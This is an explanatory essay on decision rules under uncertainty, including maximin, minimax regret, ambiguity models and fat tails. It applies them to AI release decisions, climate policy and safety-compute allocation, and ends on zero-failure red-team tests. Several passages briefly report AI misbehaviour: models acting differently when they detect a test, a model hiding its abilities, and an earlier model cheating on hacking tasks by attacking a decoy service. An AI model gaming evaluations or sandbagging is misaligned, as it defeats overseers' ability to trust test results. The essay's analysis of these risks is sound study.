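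The main change is to an axiom called independence. Under the classical axiom, someone who prefers f to g must also prefer a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, whatever h is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h pays the same in every state, because other mixtures can work as a hedge. For example, a bet on black and a bet on "red or yellow" each have uncertain odds, but a half share in both pays $50 whatever ball comes out. They also assume that a mixture of two equally attractive options is at least as good as either one. With some standard conditions, these assumptions hold if and only if the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set C.

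The rule still ignores everything except the least favourable distribution in the set. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a middle course. The chooser assigns a probability μ to each candidate distribution π, works out an action's expected utility under each one, passes those values through an increasing function φ, and averages the results:

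choose the action that maximises E_μ[φ(E_π[u])].

If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to expected utility. If φ flattens out as values rise, bad possibilities weigh more than equally large good ones. The model thus separates the amount of ambiguity, described by μ, from how much the chooser dislikes it, described by φ.

Suppose the player thinks it equally likely that the urn has no black balls or no yellow ones, and φ takes the square root of the chance of winning. Red then scores √(1/3), or 0.58, while black scores the average of √0 and √(2/3), or 0.41. "Black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.79. The player therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as people usually do.

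The smooth model can also change a release decision. In the earlier illustration, θ was equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0015, so releasing was worth either $0.9 billion or −$0.5 billion. A developer maximising expected utility releases. A developer using the smooth model with φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where x is in billions of dollars, releases if a is below about 0.86 and holds if it is above. The smooth model is more flexible than maximin, but the developer has to choose a value for a as well as a prior.

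In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) give axioms for the smooth model and examine the case where the chooser believes that data could reveal the true distribution. An urn fits this case because repeated draws would eventually reveal its contents. A test with weak elicitation fits less well, because repeating it would leave θ unknown.

### The reply that these choices are mistakes

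Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who was himself inclined to make the usual choices, published a reply alongside Ellsberg's article in 1961. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet the player gets. Under plan A, heads gives a bet on red and tails gives a bet on "black or yellow". Under plan B, heads gives a bet on black and tails gives a bet on "red or yellow". A player with the usual preferences prefers plan A's bet whichever way the coin lands. Yet both plans give exactly a 50% chance of $100 whatever colour of ball is drawn, so it is hard to see why anyone should prefer A.

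Ellsberg answered that the coin had changed the problem. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms lend some support to that answer, because the coin in plan B hedges the unknown odds. But the answer depends on the player committing to the plan before the toss, because a player who can reconsider after seeing heads would want to swap black for red.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, build a broader case from choices that unfold over time. One example, from their earlier draft *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), uses Ellsberg's urn. A player plans to bet on "black or yellow". Before the bet is settled, someone announces whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the player wins. If not, the player may bet on red or black. Since there may be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, the chance of red is now between one third and 1, and the chance of black is between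 0 and two thirds. A player who applies maximin to these ranges switches to red and ends up holding "red or yellow", the bet they had rejected.

A player who paid a small fee to enter this game would do worse in every state than one who took "red or yellow" for free. A player who foresees the switch would pay up to $33 to avoid hearing the announcement, even though the information is free, because under maximin, staying ignorant keeps a bet worth $67 instead of one worth $33.

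Players could instead force themselves to keep to the original plan, but then money already spent affects later choices. Suppose yellow pays $100 only if the player has bought that right in advance. If the right costs $30, the player buys it and plans to bet on black if the ball isn't yellow. If it costs $40, the player doesn't buy it and plans to bet on red instead. Once the ball turns out not to be yellow, the two situations differ only in the $30 already spent, yet the player bets differently. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational person should find this embarrassing.

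In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that such choices need not be embarrassing. Consequentialism, which says that a choice depends only on what can still happen, and dynamic consistency, which says that people carry out the plan they thought best at the start, are both attractive properties. Together they amount to the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's preferences violate, so anyone with those preferences has to give up part of one or the other. Siniscalchi argues that the player who declines the announcement still values information but values being bound to the plan more.

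In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues had people choose both before and after receiving a signal about the urn. Most of those who were neutral about ambiguity satisfied both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Most of those who disliked it satisfied consequentialism, which suggests that such people tend to abandon plans. Similarly, a developer that plans to release a model after a clean test may become unwilling once it sees the clean result, or it may plan to withhold the model and then decide to release it. This is one reason to fix capability thresholds in advance.

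Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why people make the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiments. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet with hidden odds may have rigged them, so people learn to avoid such bets and carry the habit into experiments where nobody can rig anything. Both authors accept that caution is rational when an opponent can influence the odds. Misuse of AI looks more like that case than like a draw from an urn, because attackers choose their targets after a release and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The argument that the usual choices are mistakes is therefore less convincing for misuse than for accidents.

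### Harsanyi's flight

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin "would lead to absurd decisions", and gave the example of a choice between two jobs. Someone living in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death, so someone following maximin stays in New York however small the chance of a crash.

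Harsanyi was arguing against the philosopher John Rawls, who had asked what principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew what their place in it would be. Rawls argued that they would use maximin and so protect whoever ended up worst off. Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility, which leads them to favour the society with the highest average utility.

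Suppose the New York job is worth 0, the Chicago job 100, and death −1,000,000. If the chance of a crash is one in 10 million, flying is worth about 99.9 on average. Maximin still forbids it. The story is usually used to criticize only maximin, but minimax regret also forbids flying when the states are "crash" and "no crash", just as it forbade release when the states were "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe".

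Defenders of maximin reply that it is meant only for cases without usable probabilities, and airlines' long safety records provide them. This reply works for the flight. If the records show that the chance of a crash is between one in 20 million and one in 5 million, the passenger can apply maximin to that range. The expected value of flying is then at least 99.8, so the passenger flies to Chicago.

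Now suppose the aircraft is a new design and the evidence rules out only crash rates above one in 1,000. The worst expected payoff of flying is about −900, so a passenger using maximin stays at home. That no longer seems absurd, since many people would refuse to board.

The reply is weaker as a general defence. Evidence comes in degrees, and nobody has said how many safe flights make a probability usable. If a passenger used expected utility above some cut-off and maximin over bare outcomes below it, one extra flight in the records could reverse the decision. Using a range of crash probabilities that narrows gradually avoids this sudden reversal, but the maximin decision then depends on the range's upper end. In this example, the passenger flies only if the evidence rules out crash rates above about one in 10,000.

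Rawls also set conditions for using maximin that the reply leaves out. Besides lacking reliable probabilities, the chooser must care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options must have possible outcomes that one could hardly accept. A developer deciding whether to release a powerful model may lack reliable probabilities and face such outcomes. But it doesn't meet the condition about gains if the model could speed up medical research, so Rawls's argument gives it little support for using maximin.

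Harsanyi's deeper complaint was that it is irrational to let a decision depend entirely on an unlikely disaster. Anderson and Zachary show how extreme that way of deciding is. They consider a person who maximises expected utility with the utility function 1 − exp(−kz), where z is the payoff and a higher k means more aversion to risk. As k grows without limit, the worst scenario dominates the calculation however small its probability, and the person makes the same choice as someone following maximin.

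### An option that nobody chooses

Minimax regret has a different problem. Suppose a developer can release a model, for a payoff of 10 if it is safe and −8 if it is dangerous, or hold it back, for a payoff of 0 either way. The largest possible regret is 8 from releasing and 10 from holding back, so a developer following the rule releases. Now suppose there is a third option, "defend", which is to hold the model back and also pay for defences against what such models can do. Its payoff is −3 if the model is safe and 4 if it is dangerous.

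| Action | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Largest regret without "defend" | Largest regret with "defend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −8 | 8 | 12 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Defend | −3 | 4 | | 13 |

The developer now holds, although it has learned nothing about the model and doesn't want the new option. The best payoff in the dangerous state has risen from 0 to 4, which adds 4 to the regret of releasing in that state. Holding now has a regret of 4 there, but its largest regret is still the 10 the developer misses out on if the model is safe.

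The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Most people expect their choice between two options to stay the same when an unwanted third option is added, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The choice can reasonably change if the new option carries information. For example, a diner who orders chicken might switch to steak on learning that the kitchen also serves snails, because a kitchen that serves snails probably has a skilled chef. In the release example, though, the new option carries no information about whether the model is dangerous.

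Minimax regret can also produce a cycle. Suppose three options have these payoffs in three states: A yields 3, 1 and 0, B yields 0, 3 and 2, and C yields 2, 0 and 4. Between A and B, A falls short of B by at most 2, while B falls short of A by up to 3, so A wins. By the same comparison, B beats C and C beats A. Whoever sets the order of the comparisons can therefore determine which option wins.

Anderson and Zachary point out that people can exploit this dependence. When a planner compares projects from several firms, the options that firms submit can affect which of the other options wins. Whoever drafts the list of options for an AI company's executives would have the same power. Anyone using minimax regret to decide on a release should probably settle the list before the test results arrive.

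The problem does not arise when the added option is dominated. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) notes that adding such an option never changes the regret of the other options, because it never raises the best payoff in any state. The paper contrasts this with how people behave. In one experiment, 36% of people offered $6 or a good pen took the pen, but 46% took the good pen when the choice also included an ugly one. Adding a dominated option like the ugly pen would not change the choice of a developer using minimax regret. "Defend" affects the choice only because it is the best option in the dangerous state.

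The economist Jörg Stoye used this limit to help defend minimax regret. As Anderson and Zachary describe it, Stoye gives eight axioms that together imply the rule. Two of them replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with weaker conditions. Under the first, adding an option that is never better than the best existing option in any state must not change the decision, unless the chooser takes the new option. The second applies the same requirement when no existing option's payoff depends on the state. Minimax regret satisfies both, so its dependence on the menu is at least systematic. Whether that makes it acceptable depends on whether one thinks missed opportunities should count, which is the point in dispute.

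In 2011 Manski defended minimax regret by arguing that a decision-maker wants a reasonable choice from the options it actually has, and need not care whether that choice would be consistent across menus it never faces. He also prefers to judge rules by their consequences rather than by the appeal of their axioms. Anderson and Zachary ran a small test of this kind, drawing random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.343 for a planner who minimised the worst cost and 0.329 for one who used minimax regret. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325. Minimax regret came close to that, but a test with symmetrical random costs can't show how it would perform against a rare catastrophe.

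### What each rule gives up

In the early 1950s the mathematician John Milnor set out ten conditions that a rule might meet when the chooser knows nothing about which state is likelier. No rule can meet all ten. Minimax regret, maximin and a rule that gives every state equal probability agree on most of them, and each fails one:

| Change to the payoff table that should not affect the ranking of existing options | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Minimax regret |
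|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a new option | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Adding the same amount to every payoff in one state | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| Splitting one state into two identical ones | Fails | Meets | Meets |

The Hurwicz rule gives the same answers as maximin in this table, but it fails the further condition that a mixture of two equally good options should be no worse than either.

Each failure can matter in practice. The misfortune that changed the maximin decision in the first section added the same amount to every payoff in one state. Assigning equal probabilities to the states goes wrong if an analyst divides "dangerous" into "dangerous through biology" and "dangerous through hacking", because this raises the total probability of danger from one half to two thirds.

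Expected utility passes all three tests when the chooser sets the prior. If the analyst splits a state, the chooser splits its probability too. This rule violates Milnor's symmetry condition, which says that relabelling the states must not affect the decision. A developer can reasonably drop symmetry if it has grounds for thinking one state more likely than another, but without such grounds its prior is a guess.

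### Wald's theorem

A decision rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, and it is a Bayes rule if it maximises expected utility for some prior. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem shows that, under fairly mild mathematical conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule. Conversely, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state a positive probability, at least when the number of states is finite. These results allow for randomised choices.

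The release example illustrates Wald's theorem. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected payoffs are 10 − 18p for releasing, 0 for holding and −3 + 7p for defending. Releasing is best if p is below 0.52, and defending is best if p is above it. At 0.52 both are worth 0.64, and at any other p the better of the two is worth more, so holding is never best. By the theorem, something must dominate it. A lottery with a 28% chance of releasing and a 72% chance of defending has an expected payoff of 0.64 whether or not the model is dangerous, which beats the 0 from holding.

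In this example, minimax regret without lotteries leads the developer to an action that no prior could justify, as does maximin. If the developer allows lotteries, minimax regret instead gives a 52% chance of releasing and 48% of defending, with a largest expected regret of 6.24. That lottery is a Bayes rule for p = 0.52.

The theorem means that someone who avoids dominated rules acts as if they had a prior, but it doesn't show which prior is right. A Bayes rule with a foolish prior can be admissible and still do great harm, so the theorem is not the decisive argument for expected utility that supporters sometimes take it to be. Its most practical use is perhaps as a check. A developer that has chosen by minimax regret can work out which priors would justify the same choice and ask whether it could believe any of them.

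### Where the prior comes from

Savage's theorem doesn't supply a prior either. Its probabilities come from a person's preferences among bets, so someone who doesn't yet know what to choose can't use the theorem to find out. Manski adds that these probabilities need not have any relation to objective reality. One developer could put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten and another at one in a million, and both could satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey a large body of work based on the view that some beliefs don't fit any single prior.

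A developer may still know something about the probabilities. Anderson and Zachary describe a method in which planners state only the limits they can defend, such as that one scenario is at least as likely as another, and then guard against the worst distribution within those limits. Suppose the developer in the example is confident only that its model is at least as likely to be safe as dangerous, so p is at most 0.5. The lowest expected payoff is then 1 for releasing, 0 for holding and −3 for defending. The developer therefore releases under maximin over this set, although it held under ordinary maximin. It also releases under expected utility for every prior in the set, because releasing is best whenever p is below 0.52, so it does not need to choose an exact prior.

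If the decision changes within the limits the developer can defend, using expected utility can't conceal the disagreement. Anyone who uses it should have to say who set the prior and what evidence they used.

### Losses without a limit

A prior can also cause trouble when the possible loss has no upper limit. Suppose releasing a model brings a $10 billion benefit but causes a loss of at least $1 billion, and the chance that the loss exceeds $x billion is 1/x. Large losses are rare, but each tenfold increase in size adds about $2.3 billion to the expected loss. Because these increases never end, the expected loss is infinite, and no finite benefit could justify the release.

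If the developer caps the loss at $1 trillion, the expected loss is $7.9 billion and it releases the model. If the cap is $1 quadrillion, the expected loss is $14.8 billion and it withholds the model. The developer's tests provide no evidence about which cap is right. The loss distribution in this example has a fat tail, meaning that extreme losses become unlikely only slowly as their size increases. If the chance of a loss above $x billion were instead 1/x², the expected loss would be about $2 billion under either cap.

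The economist Martin Weitzman derived a result of this kind for climate change in 2009 and called it the dismal theorem. In his model, people estimate the spread of possible climate damage from limited data, and their uncertainty about that spread gives the distribution a fat tail. He combined this with a standard utility function under which an extra unit of consumption becomes immensely valuable as people approach destitution. The expected value today of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is then infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount thins it enough to make this value finite. Weitzman showed that a limit on how bad things can get does make it finite, but the value may depend heavily on that limit.

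William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the distribution has a sufficiently fat tail and the utility function treats extreme poverty as unboundedly bad. Such a function implies that society should pay almost anything to remove a minute chance of ruin, and people don't treat the risk from asteroids that way. Robert Pindyck added that if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. The theorem also doesn't justify unlimited sacrifice, because an infinite value for the first unit set aside for the future doesn't mean that the hundredth is worth as much.

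These replies weaken the theorem as a guide to how much to spend, but they don't settle the question of the cap, and switching to maximin or minimax regret doesn't avoid it. If the expected loss from releasing can be arbitrarily large within the uncertainty set, the worst payoff and largest regret of releasing are unbounded too, so a developer using either rule withholds the model whatever its tests show. If withholding it could also bring unlimited losses, for instance by delaying the cure for a pandemic, neither rule can rank the two options. A developer that takes human extinction seriously therefore needs to assign it a finite loss or explain how it will decide without one.

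## Three policy studies that go beyond the point estimate: tuition, climate and safety research

Thought experiments show that the rules can disagree, but not how often they would disagree about a real policy. Some researchers have studied this by building a detailed model of a policy problem, treating its parameters or structure as uncertain, and computing what each rule recommends. Three such studies deal with college tuition, carbon emissions and the computing power that an AI company devotes to safety research. Going beyond the point estimate changed the advice on tuition, probably changed the advice on emissions less than the headline result suggests, and hardly changed the advice on safety research.

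### A tuition subsidy and 88 uncertain parameters

In 1997 the economists Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin published a model of how young American men choose their careers. Each year from age 16, a man in the model goes to school, takes a white-collar or blue-collar job, joins the military or stays at home. He looks ahead, so he may give up income now for a better-paid job later. Economists use models like this to predict the effects of untried policies. They normally estimate the parameters from survey data and then follow the plug-in rule.

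Eisenhauer and colleagues re-estimated the model's 88 parameters and worked out how far a prediction could move if the parameters took other values that fit the data. Their method, the confidence-set bootstrap, has five steps:

1. Estimate the parameters, along with a covariance matrix that describes how large their sampling errors are and how the errors move together.
2. Draw a new set of 88 values at random from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with that covariance matrix.
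3. Compute the statistical distance between the draw and the estimates, (θ − θ̂)′Σ⁻¹(θ − θ̂), where Σ is the covariance matrix. For a 90% set, discard the draw if the distance is above about 105, the value that a chi-squared variable with 88 degrees of freedom exceeds 10% of the time.
4. If the draw survives, simulate careers with and without the policy and record the difference.
5. Repeat this 30,000 times and report the smallest and largest effects.

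About 27,000 of the draws should remain. The third step tests all the parameters together because errors in some can offset errors in others. A stronger taste for school combined with a higher cost of college might fit the data almost as well as lower values of both, while a stronger taste combined with a lower cost fits badly. An ordinary bootstrap would re-estimate all 88 parameters for every new sample, but this method only simulates the model again, which saves computing time.

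With only one parameter, the method gives an ordinary confidence interval. An estimate of 3 with a standard error of about 0.75 gives the range in the earlier two-policy example, where maximin and minimax regret favoured different policies.

The point estimates imply that a $2,000 tuition subsidy adds 0.65 years to average schooling, with a 90% set from 0.15 to 1.10 years. Schooling rises at every value in the set, but whether the subsidy is worth its cost could depend on which value is right. Suppose, as an invented example, that the subsidy pays for itself if it adds at least 0.4 years. A policymaker would then adopt it under the plug-in rule, and also under minimax regret or a uniform prior, because the midpoint of the set is about 0.63. Under maximin, the policymaker would reject it because the lowest value in the set is below 0.4.

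The method used to build a range can matter as much as the confidence level. If an effect changes roughly in proportion to the parameters, the smallest and largest of 27,000 draws lie about four standard errors either side of the estimate, while an ordinary 90% interval extends only 1.6. If the tuition effect behaved this way, its ordinary 90% interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.85, and the policymaker in the invented example would adopt the subsidy under maximin too.

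The policymaker might also be able to offer the subsidy to only one group. The model divides young men into four types by their skills and tastes at 16, and Eisenhauer and colleagues ranked the types as targets for the subsidy. A uniform prior gave the same ranking as the point estimates, but maximin and minimax regret changed it.

An example with three groups and invented numbers shows how this can happen:

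| Target group | Estimated gain in schooling (years) | Range | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 1.7 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.0 to 1.6 + 0.2 | 1.9 |

The upper end of group C's range is 1.8 years. A has the highest estimate and still ranks first under a uniform prior over each range. Under maximin, the policymaker picks B, which has the best worst case. If the groups' effects can vary independently, the policymaker also picks B under minimax regret, because choosing A could mean gaining only 0.1 years when choosing C would have gained 1.8. Without C, the largest regret would be 1.1 for A and 1.3 for B, so the policymaker would pick A. With more than two options, minimax regret can therefore lead to a different choice than the point estimates, even if the ranges of the two leading options are symmetrical.

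### Choosing the confidence level by simulation

The tuition study takes the 90% level as given, although the choice of level can determine the outcome under maximin and minimax regret. In *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021) propose choosing the level by simulation before any data arrive.

They introduce the idea with an urn. A player draws 50 balls, putting each one back, and guesses the share of black balls in the urn. The payoff is 1 minus the squared error. The plug-in guess is the share in the sample, r/n, and the alternatives pull it towards one half:

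guess = λ(r/n) + (1 − λ)(1/2).

No value of λ is best for every urn. The best value is about 0.96 with a uniform prior and about 0.87 under maximin. Minimax regret gives the same answer as maximin here, because a perfect guess earns 1 whatever the urn contains. For a sample of size n, the uniform-prior value is n/(n + 2) and the maximin value is √n/(√n + 1), so the adjustment is larger in small samples. In the earlier hacking example, with 20 attempts, the plug-in estimate of 10% would become 13.6% with a uniform prior and 17.3% under maximin. The same formulas would lower an estimate of 90%, because they protect against large errors in either direction, not against danger in particular.

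The main example is a standard economics problem about Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for a bus fleet. Each month the manager either replaces a bus's engine at a fixed cost or does routine maintenance, which costs more the further the bus has travelled since its last new engine. The manager doesn't know how far the buses will travel but has records of past mileage. Blesch and Eisenhauer used the real mileage records but set the costs higher than Zurcher's, so that mileage would have a large effect on the decision.

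A cautious manager plans for the worst mileage distribution that the records don't reject at some confidence level ω. Setting ω to 0 gives the plug-in rule, and setting it to 1 means planning for the worst distribution imaginable. Caution leads the manager to keep old engines longer. For a bus at 75,000 miles, the probability of keeping the engine another month is 25% under the plug-in rule and 43% when ω is 0.95. Maintenance costs depend on the mileage at the start of the month, so a manager who expects the bus to travel a long way can use the old engine for those miles without paying more for that month's maintenance.

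If mileage follows the worst distribution at the 95% level, a manager using the plug-in rule does about 14% worse than expected. But planning for that distribution beats the plug-in rule only if actual mileage is at least about as bad as the worst case at the 50% level.

To find the best ω, Blesch and Eisenhauer took a grid of possible mileage distributions and drew 100 samples of 55 observations from each. They computed the manager's plan for every sample at levels of ω from 0 to 1, then simulated how well each plan performed under the true distribution. With a uniform prior over the distributions, the plug-in rule came first. Under minimax regret, the best ω was 0.1, and the plug-in rule came second among the rules they ranked. Under maximin, the best ω was 0.36, and the plug-in rule came last.

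Even under maximin, then, the best range was much narrower than a 90% set, because following the data already gives some protection. If the buses really traveled extreme distances, those distances would appear in the records, and a manager who followed the records would be prepared.

A developer could run a similar exercise by simulating its tests for many possible values of θ and checking which confidence level leads to the best release decisions. That level would probably be well above 0.36 if the harm from a catastrophe were a thousand times the benefit of release, since a bad plan for bus engines does far less harm. The simulation would also cover only errors that the developer knows how to simulate. Random error is easy to include, but a model hiding its abilities is harder to simulate because it would not leave a record like the one the bus manager relies on.

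### A hundred climate models

The tuition and bus studies assume that the model is right and only its parameters are uncertain, but climate economists disagree about the models themselves. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 versions of an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, emissions, warming and the damage from warming. Each version combines one of five projections of population, growth and emissions, one of two climate models, one of five ways of estimating damage, and either 2050 or 2100 as the date from which the world can remove more carbon dioxide than it emits.

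For each version, they found the path of emission cuts that maximises expected welfare, which gave them 100 candidate policies. They then scored every candidate in all 100 versions, treating each version as a possible state of the world, and measured its regret in each state against the policy designed for that state.

The researchers still used probabilities within each version, averaging welfare over the published distributions of its uncertain parameters. They applied minimax regret only to the choice between versions, for which they thought there were no agreed probabilities.

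The candidate with the smallest maximum regret cuts carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050 and soon afterwards removes more than the world emits. About 80% of the candidates reach zero only after 2050, and 30% only after 2100. The path that Rennels and colleagues found to maximise average welfare, treating all 100 versions as equally likely, reaches zero nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret policy. Under the minimax-regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the states and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the candidates, it averages 2.6°C and can reach 5°C.

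The minimax-regret policy is strict because emitting too much carbon causes far more regret than emitting too little. Exceeding the ideal amount by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon causes roughly four times as much regret on average as falling short by the same amount, and the maximum regret is about fifteen times as high.

This imbalance comes from two parts of the models, the damage estimate and the projection of population, growth and emissions. Four of the five damage methods assume that warming lowers output in a given year. The fifth, from a 2015 paper by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, assumes that warming slows economic growth, so the losses build up. An economy that loses 1% of its output each year is always 1% smaller, but one whose growth rate falls by one percentage point is about 63% smaller after a century. The projection matters because a policy designed for low emissions cuts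 them slowly, which is very costly if emissions turn out to be high.

Rennels and colleagues attribute the faster cuts to the move from maximising expected welfare to avoiding regret. Another of their results makes this less clear. They also looked for the candidate with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. With equal weights on the states,

average regret = average of the best possible welfare − average welfare of the policy.

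The first term is the same for every policy, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare. A planner who chose from the 100 candidates by expected utility, with equal probabilities, would therefore also reach zero by 2050.

The researchers found the path that takes nearly thirty years longer, which is not among the 100 candidates, by searching all possible paths. They chose the path with the smallest maximum regret from the candidates only, so part of the gap may come from this difference. Among the candidates, the two rules give similar advice until 2050. After that, the policy with the lowest average regret waits several decades longer before removing more carbon than the world emits.

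Both rules also depend on which models are on the list. Two of the five damage estimates come from a 2017 study by Howard and Sterner, so equal weighting gives that study 40% of the weight. Listing a study twice has no such effect under minimax regret, but one extreme model can determine the result. The states with the highest regret mostly use the damage estimate from Burke and colleagues, and a planner who rejected that estimate would probably choose slower cuts.

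That estimate also needed a limit, because over several centuries it implies that warming could raise output in cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland to thousands of times its normal level. Rennels and colleagues capped the gains at 500% of normal output in any year, while losses can't exceed 100%. As with unlimited losses from an AI catastrophe, the analysts had to choose a bound before the rule could produce sensible results.

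### Computing power for safety research

The third study applies minimax regret to AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks how much computing power an AI company should commit to safety research before anyone knows how productive that research will be.

The company starts with 50% of its computing power on research that makes its models more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. The monthly hazard is the chance that this happens in a given month if it hasn't already, and it depends on how capable the models are and how fast they are improving. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). If H is the sum of the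 hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

A regulator chooses the shares that minimise this probability, within two limits. Customers can lose no more than a fixed amount of service, which in the main case is 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

Gan assumes the catastrophe probabilities in the scenario rather than estimating them. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also runs the model with 25%. The baseline productivity of safety research comes from a judgement in the same example, which Gan interprets to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75% to 40%.

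Gan uses 13 "technologies" to represent uncertainty about safety research. One is the baseline, nine change a single feature and three combine several changes. In some, safety research is a quarter, half or one and a half times as productive as in the baseline, or becomes more productive as models improve. In others, its findings lose part of their value for stronger models, its output grows with the company's total computing power, or some danger remains after the 18 months. Three include a spillover into capability, so that each unit of computing power spent on safety also advances capability as much as 0.2 units spent on capability research.

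The regulator must commit to one set of shares that stays within both limits in all 13 technologies. Its regret in each is the probability of catastrophe minus the lowest probability it could have reached within the same limits if it had known the technology. Gan tested 11,804 sets of shares and found the one with the smallest maximum regret. The answer depends on whether the computing power used for capability research can serve customers once that research is finished:

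| Can the freed computing power serve customers? | Chosen shares: capability, safety, customers | Largest regret without spillover | Largest regret overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50%, 14.5%, 35.5% | 0.00 points | 5.90 points |
| No | 41%, 14%, 45% | 0.15 points | 4.86 points |

With larger limits on lost service, the largest regret rises to as much as 8.36 percentage points. It never exceeds 0.28 points for the ten technologies without spillover.

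Regret is low in those ten because the technology affects how much safety research achieves but not what it costs customers. A regulator can choose from the same sets of shares whether safety research is productive or not, and roughly the same set is best, so the uncertainty hardly changes the advice. If the regulator knew the baseline was right, the best fixed shares would be 50%, 14.8% and 35.2% in the first case and 40.7%, 14.3% and 45% in the second.

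If safety work also improves the models, an effect called spillover, capable models arrive sooner and customers lose less service. A regulator who knew spillover existed would devote a larger share to safety research. One who has to commit in advance can't, because that allocation would break the limit on lost service if there were no spillover. In the first case, learning whether spillover exists would reduce the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would leave it at 5.90.

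A choice with low regret can still carry a high risk. For the technology with the most danger remaining after the 18 months, the shares chosen in the first case have zero regret but a 99.25% probability of catastrophe. No other choice within the regulator's budget would have done better, but stopping development was not among its options.

Measuring regret in percentage points also makes differences look small when catastrophe is nearly certain. Reducing H by 0.5 multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.65, whatever that chance was. This lowers a 58% probability of catastrophe to about 31%, but a 99.25% probability only to about 98.8%. Gan acknowledges that measuring regret in terms of hazard could produce a different ranking in the most dangerous cases.

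### When uncertainty changed the advice

In these studies, the amount of uncertainty mattered less than whether it affected which option was best. The probability of catastrophe under Gan's chosen shares varies from about 31% to over 99% across the technologies, but the advice barely changes. In the climate study, the best date for reaching zero emissions ranges from 2040 to after 2100, and being wrong in one direction is much worse than being wrong in the other.

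Deciding whether to release a model is more like the climate problem, because the best action depends on whether θ is above or below the break-even risk. Choosing between safeguards can be more like Gan's problem. If one safeguard blocks 90% of attempts at misuse and another blocks 70% at the same price, the first is better whatever θ is, so a developer can choose it while still very unsure how dangerous its model is.

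Moving away from the point estimate led the cautious bus manager to put off replacing engines, but it led the climate planner to spend more and act sooner. In a release decision, whether it favours holding the model back depends partly on how uncertain the benefits are. In the earlier example with a factor-5 interval, the benefit was exactly $1 billion and the developer held the model back under minimax regret. Suppose the benefit could instead be anywhere from a third of a billion dollars to $3 billion, whatever θ is. The largest regret is then about $2.2 billion from releasing and $2.9 billion from holding, so the developer releases. An analysis that gives a range for the harm but a single figure for the benefit tends to favour holding.

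The climate study's method could also help developers. A developer could list several accounts of how its test scores relate to real harm, use probabilities within each account where it has good evidence for them, and apply minimax regret across the accounts. The most alarming account would often determine the result, as one damage estimate largely did for climate policy, so the developer would need a standard for which accounts to include.

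Gan's result on spillover is relevant to choosing which tests to pay for. More precise information has little value if the developer would make the same choice anyway. A developer that is already fairly sure its model is too dangerous to release to everyone may gain more from finding out whether vetted users can keep the model secure than from measuring its abilities again, because their security determines whether a restricted release is viable.

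## What a test that finds nothing allows one to conclude

In a red-team test, testers write prompts or set up situations that might lead a model to do something dangerous, and count how often it does. The most reassuring result is no failures. In one test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra faced extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a decoy service nearby. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the decoy in 55% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

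### The rule of three

Suppose a model gets through n independent trials without failing. Let p be the probability that it fails in any one trial. The point estimate of p is 0/n, which is zero whether n is 5 or 5 million. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) warns against reading this estimate as proof that p is zero, but shows that a run without failures can support an upper bound on p.

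The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

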